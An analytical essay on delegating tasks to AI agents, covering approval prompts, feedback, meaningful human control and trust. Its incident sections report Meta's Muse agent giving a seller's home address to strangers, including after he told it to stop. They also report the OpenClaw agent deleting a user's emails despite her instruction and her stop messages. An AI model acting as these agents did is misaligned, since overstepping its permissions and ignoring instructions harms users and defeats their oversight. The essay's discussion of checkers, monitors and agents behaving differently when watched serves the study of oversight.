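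Seeing mistakes made people somewhat more cautious. The share of participants who used "never share" at least once rose from 68% in questions without unnecessary data to about 79% in questions with it. The share who used "always share" at least once fell from about 83% to 74%. The fall is weaker evidence because only a quarter of the questions contained unnecessary data, which gave participants fewer chances to choose "always share" in them.

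The study used imaginary requests, so participants risked no real data and had no urgent task to finish. People who are tired of prompts and want their flight booked may be less careful than the participants were.

Wu and colleagues propose handing many of these decisions to a separate program that predicts what each user would allow, based on the user's own earlier choices and those of similar people. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall, 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% without any history for the user. An error rate of 15% seems acceptable for a music playlist but far too high for a passport number, so the program would still need to send sensitive cases back to the user. It would also learn from users' choices that were often too generous.

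### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on real work. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let it run. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

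Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but some of the increase may occur simply because users who get no approval prompts have to interrupt to object, when they could otherwise have refused a prompt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

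Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than preventing harm, and these reasons match several of Falcone and Castelfranchi's categories. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and changed the requirements in 5%. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, which is substitution, and in a further 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

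Claude Code also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation before an action. Offering a choice between approaches gives the user a say in the strategy while there is still time to change it. But the agent decides when to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, so the exact percentages depend on how the model interpreted its own sessions.

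People check less closely as the work gets harder. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step of a long job takes more effort, and experienced users may also assign more of the long jobs.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the agent Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings one Saturday in September 2026. One was a Logitech keyboard listed for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. A buyer named Usman agreed on a price with the agent, received Robb's home address and said he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. He arrived at about 9:15. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a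 negative rating.

Usman had brought his wife and daughter, and he believed the whole time that he was talking to Robb. Robb didn't know about the offer, the deal or the visit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. (The price is uncertain. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* puts it at $10, while Mint has $600, which is hard to believe for a keyboard listed at CA$15.)

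Robb at first said he had never approved any of this, but when he went through the records with Meta, he found that he had given a relevant permission. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse had let him choose between one-time and lasting permission to message buyers, and he had picked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He still expected the agent to ask him before it accepted an offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings, but Robb said it promised to explain the permission more clearly.

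Both sides have a point. On Marketplace, people accept offers, arrange pickups and give out addresses by sending messages, so the permission for messages covered nearly every decision in the sale. Robb had expected the agent to chat with buyers and leave the decisions to him, but the setting didn't separate the two.

Feedback was the element of control Robb lacked that night. Usman arrived several hours after the deal, and the account was Robb's own, so he could have cancelled with a single message if he had known. Muse notified him only after Usman had left. Even an immediate notification, though, would have come too late to stop the agent from sending the address. For that, Robb would have needed a prompt beforehand.

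Once Robb had feedback, his intervention failed. He told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and the agent accepted the new rule. He also told it to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it would comply. It gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which also relays the Guardian's reporting. For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, whose report appears in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). A Kasbah agent couldn't have made this error, because its program enforced the limit. Robb eventually disconnected Muse from most of his apps, a direct intervention that didn't require the agent to follow an instruction.

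Most of this account comes from Robb and his screenshots, and they don't establish why the agent behaved as it did. Muse told him that it had wrongly combined two permissions, one to use the address as a pickup location and one to send automatic replies. That fits the facts, but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence about the cause.

### The inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, and hers ran on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

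The Windows Central article *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too large. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets too long, OpenClaw performs *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version, and the shorter version left out her instruction. She had also removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

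Yue did have feedback. According to ASCII.jp's *メタの“AI安全性”責任者、AIエージェントにメールを全部消されそうになる*, the agent announced that it would throw out everything in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Unlike Robb, who never knew the strategy behind his sale, she knew the agent's strategy while most of the damage was still avoidable.

She could not stop the agent from her phone. According to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, she wrote "do not do that", then "stop, don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes by hand. Accounts of the damage range from an attempted deletion, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), to the loss of the whole inbox.

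Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop" on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If that is right, none of her three messages triggered it, because each contained other words. The command would have acted on the program directly, whereas her messages went to the model to interpret. A person in a hurry can't be expected to know this, and with a stop button on her phone she wouldn't have needed to.

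The failure had started earlier, with the request for approval. Yue wanted to keep control, but her instruction existed only as text in the agent's conversation. Afterwards the agent offered to save it as a permanent rule in a file that compaction doesn't affect. The agent would then no longer lose the rule, but it could still fail to follow it. If Yue had let the agent read her mail but not delete it, it could have made all the suggestions she wanted and would have been unable to empty the inbox, even if it forgot her instruction.

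### Is it enough to approve every action?

These cases seem to support the view that users keep control by approving every action. An approval prompt that displayed the message with Robb's address would probably have stopped it from being sent, and a prompt enforced outside the model would have kept Yue's mail in place. Prior approval is hard to replace when the user can recognise that an action is harmful but can't reverse it.

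A user can approve every step an agent takes and still get an outcome that nobody approved. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users express their wishes for the whole task, software asks for permission for single operations, and harm occurs in the outcome. An approval record might list 47 approved operations without showing what they lead to together.

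Huang's examples are evidence that approval was missing at the decisive step, but they only weakly support the claim that approval fails when it is present. They include Yue's inbox, an agent that deleted a company database while building software for an investor, and an Amazon coding tool that caused a 13-hour outage when it deleted and recreated a cloud environment. Yue had approved none of the inbox deletions. In the other two cases, Huang describes operations that nobody challenged, which doesn't mean that anybody reviewed and accepted them. A prompt before the deletion might have prevented the harm in all three.

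The objection is still correct in principle. Suppose the camera agent asks its user to approve three messages to the same buyer over a week. The first mentions that two more cameras and several lenses are for sale, the second gives the address for a pickup on Thursday, and the third moves the pickup to the following Monday because the seller will be away for the weekend. Each message is reasonable on its own, but from all three a stranger could learn where to find expensive equipment in an empty home. The user approved every message but may never have considered them together, because the prompts arrived days apart and each showed only one message.

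Feng and colleagues' warning about rubber-stamping applies here too. Users reportedly approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* attributes to Anthropic. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve carelessly. But a user who approves without looking has little more than what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

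Anthropic concludes that good oversight doesn't require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Its data give this some support, because only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked only about those, the user would see one action in 125 and would have time to read it properly. But this depends on identifying the right actions. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and under the permission, the message with Robb's address counted as an ordinary reply to a buyer.

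An automatic checker can take over part of this selection. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, for example, a checker decides whether actions may proceed. The software developer Simon Willison considers this better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that by Anthropic's own figures it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A checker moves control to a third party, so the user needs a way to know how well the checker works.

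Neither selective approval nor a checker that looks at one action at a time would catch the three messages about the camera. Catching them requires tracking their combined effect, as a total spending limit does for money. Huang describes proposals of this kind, including coding tools that have the user approve the desired end state before the agent writes any code. A stricter framework from Google DeepMind would allow people to delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome.

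This is too strict as a general rule, because no program can verify that $370 was a good price for the camera. But users can often state part of the outcome precisely. A program could check that no more than ten emails are deleted in a day, or that nobody receives the seller's address before the seller has agreed to a pickup.

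## When control over strategy ends and trust remains

A user has lost control over strategy when they still decide what the agent should bring about but can no longer usefully affect how it does so. For example, a person who has an agent sell their camera can raise the minimum price, call off the sale, or decide afterwards that $340 wasn't enough. But they may have no say in whether the agent starts with a high asking price, keeps an eager buyer waiting, or cuts the price on a Saturday.

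Losing control over strategy isn't always bad, and in open delegation users give it up deliberately. It matters when users think they have control and don't, or when they care how the agent gets the result. For example, a seller whose agent got $370 by hiding a scratch has met the goal but may still be appalled by the method.

### Five tests of control over a strategy

The earlier definitions of delegation, discretion and control suggest five tests. The list is new here, and nobody has validated it as a scale.

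- Could the user have specified the strategy beforehand?
- Could the user have predicted what kind of strategy the agent would use?
- Can the user see the strategy in time to act on it?
- Can the user change it or stop it?
- Can the user judge afterwards whether it was any good?

A user may be able to predict a strategy they couldn't have specified. Someone who takes a rattling car to a mechanic expects the mechanic to look for a loose part, but couldn't write the instructions for finding it. A user who judges a strategy only after the job is finished can't change how that job was done, but can use the judgment to change the strategy for similar jobs they delegate later.

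Here is how four agents do:

| Agent | Specify | Predict its kind | See it in time | Change or stop it | Judge it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling agent with a fixed price curve | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Chess engine | No | Only that it will play strong, legal moves | Yes | Yes | The result, but rarely the strategy |
| Language-model negotiator | In outline | Roughly | If the user reads the messages | Depends on the product | Poorly |
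| Agent with broad account access | No | No | Often not | Depends on the user's access and speed | Usually, once the harm comes to light |

Kasbah used fixed-curve agents to sell goods. Its users did well on every test, though they never learned how their sales would have gone under a different curve.

Suppose a user plays correspondence chess, under rules that allow engines, and lets the engine choose the moves. On move 20 the engine proposes giving up a rook. Before sending the move, the user sees it and the continuation the engine expects, and can play something else. The user has full feedback and full power to intervene, but overruling the engine will nearly always make their position worse. After the game they know who won, but they don't know whether the rook sacrifice decided it unless they ask another engine.

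An agent with broad account access creates almost the opposite problem. Matt Robb didn't need expertise to see that strangers shouldn't have his address, but he found out too late. Summer Yue could tell immediately that her agent shouldn't be emptying her inbox but couldn't stop it from her phone. Better notifications and a working stop button would have given both of them much more control, though no button would help the chess player.

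The negotiator is in between. Participants in Project Deal couldn't change or stop anything once trading began, but a commercial product could let users do both. Judging the negotiator's work is a harder problem, since participants rated deals made by the stronger and weaker models as equally fair.

Where control ends depends on the test used. The chess player has complete control over the engine if control means being able to stop it, but hardly any if it means being able to judge its moves. Seeing what an agent is doing and being able to stop it should matter most to someone who mainly wants to prevent a disaster, while someone who wants the agent to do the job better has to be able to judge what it did.

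### The argument from superior competence

The chess player's position suggests a general argument:

1. A user controls a strategy only if they can intervene in it usefully.
2. To intervene usefully, the user must be able to judge the strategy.
3. A user whose agent is more competent at the task can't judge its strategy.
4. Therefore, a user whose agent is more competent doesn't control its strategy and can only trust it.

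Falcone and Castelfranchi come close to this when they point out that a more intelligent agent is less passively obedient, so its solution is less likely to be exactly what the user had in mind. But their point is about whether the user can predict the solution, and a user can be surprised by a solution and still recognise it as a good one. The argument therefore needs its other premises.

The premise that control requires *useful* intervention seems right. Someone who replaced the engine's moves at random would be intervening constantly, but nobody would say they controlled the game. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a similar point about weapons. A person can be "in the loop" and still lack the information or options to influence what matters, for example if their whole job is to press a button when a light comes on.

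The premise that users must be able to judge the strategy to intervene usefully is weaker. Users often step in because they have changed their minds or know something the agent doesn't, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. A seller who discovers that the camera's flash is broken should tell the agent, even if they can't judge how it sets the price.

A user's vetoes can also be useful when their judgement is poor, if the mistakes they prevent are expensive enough. Let p be the probability that the agent's plan is good. The user stops a bad plan with probability d and, by mistake, a good plan with probability f. Stopping a bad plan saves G, and stopping a good one costs L. On average the vetoes help if (1 − p)dG is greater than pfL, which gives

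d/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (L/G)

If 90% of the agent's plans are good, and stopping a good plan does as much harm as allowing a bad one, the user must be more than nine times as likely to stop a bad plan as a good one for their vetoes to help. If 99% are good, the ratio rises to 99. The argument is therefore correct that users need to be more discerning as the agent improves. But if allowing a bad plan does fifty times as much harm as stopping a good one, the ratio falls from 99 to about 2. Many people could manage that, at least for plans like deleting every email before February 15. A user who can no longer improve an agent's ordinary decisions can therefore still prevent some disasters.

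The premise about competence is too strong. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A seller who could never have found a collector willing to pay $390 can still see that $390 is a good offer. Competence also varies by domain. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe ability this way, so that colleagues might trust someone with a technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Similarly, an agent may know the camera market far better than the seller does but not know that the seller would rather give the camera to a niece than sell it to a dealer for $250.

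The premise does hold where users can't judge a strategy from the plan and can't clearly judge it from the result. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives surgeons and plumbers as examples. Their customers have to let them decide how to fix the problem, so they can pass off work that is careless, or even against the customer's interests, as an honest use of their discretion. Strategy is harder to judge in negotiation than in chess, because a chess game ends in a result that nobody disputes, while a seller who got $340 never learns what a better negotiator would have got.

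When users can't recognise a good strategy from either the plan or the result, they can still supply facts, change the goal and block outcomes they recognise as bad. They depend on the agent for the rest, which may be most of what they wanted it to do.

The original conclusion also leaves out the option of not delegating. A user who does delegate can sometimes limit the outcome or have someone else check the strategy.

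### Limits and checkers

A user who limits the outcome, such as by setting a minimum price for the camera, still doesn't control the agent's strategy but has less at stake in it. In Baier's analysis of trust, A trusts B with some valued thing C. On her analysis, a spending limit reduces C but doesn't remove the trust. Someone who gives an agent a payment card with $50 on it trusts the agent with $50, plus whatever else the agent can reach.

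A checker, whether a person or a program, can judge what the user can't. The chess player could consult a second engine about the rook. But Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) argue in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* that control also requires trust. The user has to trust the control or the person exercising it, the agent to respond properly to being monitored, and perhaps the authorities behind the arrangement. Adding a checker therefore moves at least some of the user's trust elsewhere.

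Adding a checker can help, even though the checker needs checking too, if its job is simpler than the agent's or it makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of twenty. A checker that catches nine in ten of those mistakes cuts the rate to one in two hundred. But if the nine-in-ten figure comes from tests on other agents' mistakes, and the checker runs on the same model as this agent, it may miss exactly the mistakes this agent makes. The true rate could then be close to one in twenty, and the user would no longer be reviewing the work.

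### Control without operating the agent

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a more radical reply, that a person can control a system without intervening in it at all. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. Many governments and researchers liked the principle but lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based theirs on the philosophy of free will, where Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper turns these into two necessary conditions for control over a machine, called *tracking* and *tracing*.

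Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In the paper's example, a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off, and concludes that Federer is the champion. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer then does win this year's final. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

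An agent can also do the right thing by luck. In the paper's example, a program learns to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies and labels them all correctly. It does this by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

One could test whether an agent selling a camera meets the tracking condition by changing the reasons and the facts. A tester could tell the agent that the money is needed by Friday and see whether it lowers the price sooner, or scratch the lens and see whether the listing mentions the scratch. A wish for quick money is hardly a moral reason, so the first example stretches the account, but the same kind of test works. If the agent's behavior follows changes like these across a wide range of cases, it meets the condition, even if nobody reads its messages.

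Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. In one of the paper's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

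The paper's aircraft example shows how this answers the argument from superior competence. Collision-avoidance systems can make a plane swerve away from another one, and in a split-second emergency the default policy is for the pilot to defer to the system. The pilot can override it but usually has no time to judge the manoeuvre. The pilot's job is to check before the flight, or have others check, that the system will let the pilot do what they ought to do. On this view, a user of a superior agent can keep control by choosing, inspecting and setting up the agent properly, so the premise that control requires useful intervention during the work is false.

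This is a helpful way for designers to think. It also suggests changing the agent's surroundings when changing the agent is too hard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Yue could have given her agent a copy of her inbox. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have since worked on turning the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving.

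This definition offers less to an individual user, because the human reasons that the system must track don't have to be the user's. They can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. This is deliberate and often sensible, since a car should obey traffic laws whatever its driver thinks of them. But an agent that reliably served a marketplace's interest in quick sales could be under human control even if the seller didn't control it. The person who understands the system may likewise be a developer the seller will never meet.

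The account also requires the tracking to be demonstrable. A person selling one camera can't rerun the sale with a scratch added to test for it. They have to rely on somebody else's tests, and therefore on that person's competence and honesty. Tracking describes well what a user should want from a strategy they can't supervise, but most users have to take it on trust that a particular agent has it.

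### What a user trusts

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions for relying on an agent, the user's trust includes three beliefs. *Competence* is the belief that the agent can do the task. *Disposition* is the belief that it will do the task, and in time. *Dependence* is the belief that the user needs the agent for the task, or at least does better with it than without it. A seller who thinks the agent is able and willing but would rather haggle in person has no reason to delegate.

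Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to economists and game theorists who reduce trust to a single probability. Suppose two agents each have an 80% chance of selling the camera within the month. One always works at it but writes poor listings, while the other writes excellent listings but sometimes abandons a job. The user should give the first a better description of the camera and monitor the second, but can't tell which agent needs which from the probability alone.

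*Strict trust* is reliance on the agent's own competence and disposition, without controls to compensate for shortcomings in either. *Broad trust* (Falcone and Castelfranchi call it global trust) is confidence in the whole arrangement, including any controls and guarantees. A buyer who would never send $400 to a stranger may send it through a marketplace that refunds payments when goods don't arrive. The buyer has broad trust in the purchase but little strict trust in the seller.

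In *controlled delegation*, the user gets enough feedback and can intervene enough to change how the agent does the task. Otherwise, the user relies on strict trust. One job can involve both. For example, a seller who approves every payment but never reads the negotiations controls the spending but trusts the agent to negotiate.

Mayer and colleagues treat risk as central to trust. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The definition concerns willingness rather than action. Someone can take a risk without trust because they have no alternative, or cooperate without trust because a manager will punish cheating.

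Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but nobody will trust that boss with bad news. And if a person behaves well only because of strong outside controls, others may predict the behavior correctly and still refuse to be vulnerable once the controls are gone. In their model, trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable). A serious lack of any of these can undermine trust. Ability corresponds to competence, and the other two describe disposition in more detail. For example, many users would rightly hesitate to trust an agent that cheated buyers to put its user's interests first.

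In *Trust* (1991), her Tanner Lectures, Baier writes that to trust someone is to let them decide how best to serve one's welfare in some matter, and to wait a while before asking them to account for what they did. Trust is therefore an alternative to vigilance. In her earlier essay, a parent gives a child an important letter to post. Even this apparently closed delegation calls for discretion, because some mailboxes in Manhattan are sealed after dark. If the child finds the box sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top of the box or wander off looking for another one.

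Discretion has limits even when the parties never discuss them. In Baier's example, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better betrays the parents' trust, even if he means well. But the wider the discretion, the harder it is to say what counts as a failure. An agent told to accept nothing under $300 has clearly failed if it accepts $280, while an agent told to get a good price has an arguable defense for almost any result. This discretion makes the help valuable, but it also makes harm possible. Baier concludes that trust exposes people especially to harm they haven't noticed yet and to disguised ill will.

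### Whether anyone can trust software

Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for software. Baier distinguishes trust, which she defines as reliance on someone's good will, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to set their clocks. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) draws on similar considerations to argue that nobody can trust AI. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to have emotions and others require it to be capable of bearing responsibility, and AI meets neither requirement. AI does satisfy the "rational" account, on which trust is a calculated bet on future behavior, but Ryan denies that this is trust. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in its summary, someone making such a bet needn't consider why the other party behaves as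 it does. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI takes responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

Others are more permissive about when trust is appropriate. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) discusses a dispute between the philosophers Baron and Fan. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain, as long as they have sound inductive evidence for it. Fan replies that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

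Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies to parties whom the trusting person *perceives* as acting with a will of their own. By that standard, someone who chats with a language-model agent all day might trust it, while a Kasbah seller could only have relied on the price curve. The definition describes how users feel but doesn't establish whether they should feel that way.

What the user is counting on matters more for control than whether we call it trust or reliance. Ryan is probably right that current software doesn't earn trust in Baier's full sense, and calling it reliance helps remind users that the agent won't feel bad if it mishandles their inbox. But "reliance" makes very different situations sound alike. A Kasbah seller relied on a habit, as Kant's neighbors did. Someone who gives an agent broad discretion needs more than a habit, because the agent has to act sensibly in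 cases like the sealed mailbox. Baier herself says that trustworthiness isn't mechanical dependability. The user needs the agent to have a disposition that serves the same purpose as good will and still guides it in situations nobody planned for. "Strict trust" can refer to reliance on that disposition without settling whether the agent means well.

### What control does to trust

Control can replace strict trust, because an agent's disposition hardly matters if the user checks every message. Control can also supplement trust. Someone who thinks an agent is almost good enough may delegate to it anyway if there is a refund policy or a spending limit. Falcone and Castelfranchi call control antagonistic to strict trust, but say it can complete a broader kind of trust when trust in the agent's own willingness and competence falls short.

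They also claim that control can increase strict trust by making the agent more willing or more effective. An employee may work harder knowing that someone will look at the results. They accept that control can also make an agent less reliable, depending on the circumstances. For example, a buyer who has to wait six hours for the camera's owner to approve each reply may buy another camera.

*Trust and control* (2000), an earlier article on the same subject, distinguishes control that prevents violations and mistakes by influencing the agent from control that limits the damage after they happen. A button that cancels a sale limits the damage in the same way for any agent. Influence works only on an agent whose behavior depends on whether someone is watching, and such an agent's good behavior under supervision is poor evidence of what it will do alone. A Kasbah agent behaved the same whether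 or not anyone was watching, but someone has to find out whether a language-model agent does too.

Control also gives users evidence about whether to trust an agent, though that evidence may be limited. Every message a user reads and approves is a small test of the agent, so the user can begin with tight control and loosen it as the results come in. People usually come to trust a new employee this way, and Anthropic's experienced users seem to do something similar when they move from approving each action to letting the agent run.

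### Why a good record on small tasks may not carry over

Giubilini, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, quotes Maria Rosaria Taddeo's definition of trust between artificial agents. One agent calculates the share of another's past actions that achieved a similar goal, and trusts it if that share is above a threshold. Many people judge software the same way, so an agent that has sold two hundred small items without trouble seems to them ready to sell a car.

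After n independent jobs without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 clean sales put it below about 1%. If a failure means losing a $15 item, the expected loss is at most about 15 cents per sale. If the same rate applied to a $30,000 car, the expected loss could be as much as $300. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the user would need about 30,000 clean sales, more than most people will make in their lives.

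This calculation also holds only if large jobs fail for the same reasons as small ones. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that lost her instruction in the real one. Her evidence was accurate, but more tests on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem. Taddeo's phrase "similar goal" doesn't capture this difference, because the goal was the same in both inboxes.

A record can also be good for the wrong reason, as the wolf classifier's was. An agent that always takes the first offer above the minimum price will look excellent as long as first offers happen to be good. Users who can't judge a negotiation will also count a sale as a success when the agent could have got $30 more. A success rate counts all actions equally, so an agent that sends 999 harmless messages and one that reveals the user's address scores 99.9%.

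An agent's disposition may also change with the stakes. An agent built to serve its supplier has little to gain from misusing its discretion over a $15 keyboard, but much more over a car or a business account. An agent that behaves well only because it expects someone to check would build the same clean record as one that behaves well without checks.

To rely on an agent without controlling it, a user would want evidence of how it handles jobs of the same size and kind, including awkward ones, and how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Tests that change the user's reasons are more useful than more routine successes, because they can distinguish an agent that serves the user from one that has been lucky. Few users can run such tests, so an independent evaluator would probably have to, and the user would have to trust the evaluator. The user also needs some way to find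 out about failures, because otherwise the agent's record will stay clean no matter what it does.

Baier thinks the best reason to trust someone to take care of something you value is that they value it too. Companies can imitate this to a small extent by charging a commission. If the firm behind a selling agent earns 5% of the price, it gains 50 cents from every extra $10, which aligns its interests with the seller's only slightly better than a flat fee per sale would. The firm would still prefer two quick sales at $340 to one slow sale at $370.

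Most users won't have evidence like this for some time, but they can still trust the agent more with some decisions than with others. They can let it act freely where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, and keep control where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. The camera seller might let the agent haggle as it likes above $310 but require their own approval for anything that mentions an address. When the agent moves on from the camera to the car, the seller should take back some of the control they gave up, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

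## Outcomes the user did not foresee

An *unforeseen outcome* is a result, or a way of reaching it, that the user did not expect when delegating. Open delegation makes such outcomes normal. People often use "unforeseen" as if it meant the same as "unforeseeable", "unintended" or "unwanted", but the words mean different things. Suppose a seller tells an agent to get at least $300 for a camera within thirty days:

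- The agent discovers that the camera belongs to a small early production run and sells it to a collector for $520. The seller didn't foresee this but is delighted, so it is a welcome surprise.
- The marketplace's bank fails the night after the sale and freezes the money. This is probably *unforeseeable*, since no reasonable amount of care would have led the seller to expect it. The collector was only unforeseen, because the seller could have looked up the serial number.
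- Strangers send questions about the camera at midnight. The seller expected this and put up with it. The messages are *unintended*, because the seller wasn't trying to bring them about, but they are not unforeseen.
- The camera sells for $300 on the second day, and a week later the seller misses it. The seller foresaw and intended the sale, and it is now *unwanted*.

A user has a reason to complain about an outcome they didn't want, even if they could have foreseen it and perhaps written better instructions. What people can foresee also changes over time. Before August 2026, few people would have worried that an agent sent to book a gym class might remove a stranger from the waiting list, but anyone who has read about that case can now take it into account.

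### Help that goes beyond the request

An agent can surprise the user by trying to serve them better than they asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by how the task the agent takes on differs from the one the user delegated. For example, a seller might delegate the task "Sell my camera on this site for $400."

- *Literal help*: the agent does exactly that.
- *Overhelp*: the agent goes beyond the request without changing the user's plan. It sells the camera on the site for $400 and also arranges insured shipping.
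- *Critical help*: the agent achieves the result that matters but changes the plan. Nobody on the site is buying, so it sells the camera for $400 through a collectors' forum.
- *Critical overhelp*, or overcritical help: the agent changes the plan and also does more than the user asked. It sells the camera through the forum and arranges the insured shipping.
- *Hypercritical help*: the agent serves an interest that the user didn't take into account, and neither carries out the request nor fully achieves its result. It sees a photography course in the seller's calendar for next week and keeps the camera.

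Falcone and Castelfranchi want agents to be capable of more than literal help because users make bad requests. The user may ask for something that is impossible, defeats its own purpose, endangers their other goals, or is worse than an alternative they don't know about. To improve on such a request, the agent has to work out the goals behind it and find other ways to reach them.

This can lead to what they call *collaborative conflicts*, in which the agent sincerely wants to help but the user objects. They expect most of these conflicts to end quickly because the user has usually *entitled* the agent to take some initiative, meaning that both sides know the user is committed not to oppose the initiative or even be surprised by it.

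The conflict is more serious if the agent's initiative damages the user's other plans. The forum sale may break the seller's promise to sell the camera to a buyer on the site, or the agent may pay for shipping that the seller has already bought. The seller and the agent may also disagree about what an action will achieve. The agent counts the forum sale as $400, while the seller knows that buyers there often send things back. Finally, the seller may agree that the forum was the better choice and still object, even after a good result, that the agent had no right to make it.

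More intelligent help is harder to predict because it depends on more things. Literal help depends mainly on the request, which the user wrote. Critical help also depends on the facts the agent has discovered and the alternatives it can think of, and hypercritical help depends on its picture of the user's interests as well. If the user could guess each of these three correctly 90% of the time, and the guesses were independent, they would guess all three correctly only about 73% of the time. A more capable agent is harder to predict because it finds facts and alternatives that are new to the user.

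Mistakes about the user's interests also matter more with a hypercritical agent, because it acts on what it believes those interests are. The same mistakes do little harm with a literal agent.

Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023), in *Redefining User Expectations*, tested how people react to critical help. In an exhibition hall in Rome, 84 visitors asked a small humanoid robot for a virtual tour of art from their favorite period. Each visitor took a literal tour and a critical tour, in varying order. For the literal tour, the robot chose the most important works from that period. For the critical tour, it could include important works from other periods, and it tried to avoid rooms that were crowded and noisy in the simulation.

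| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| The tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| The robot's choice, given the preferences the visitor had stated (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 for very negative to 5 for very positive) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

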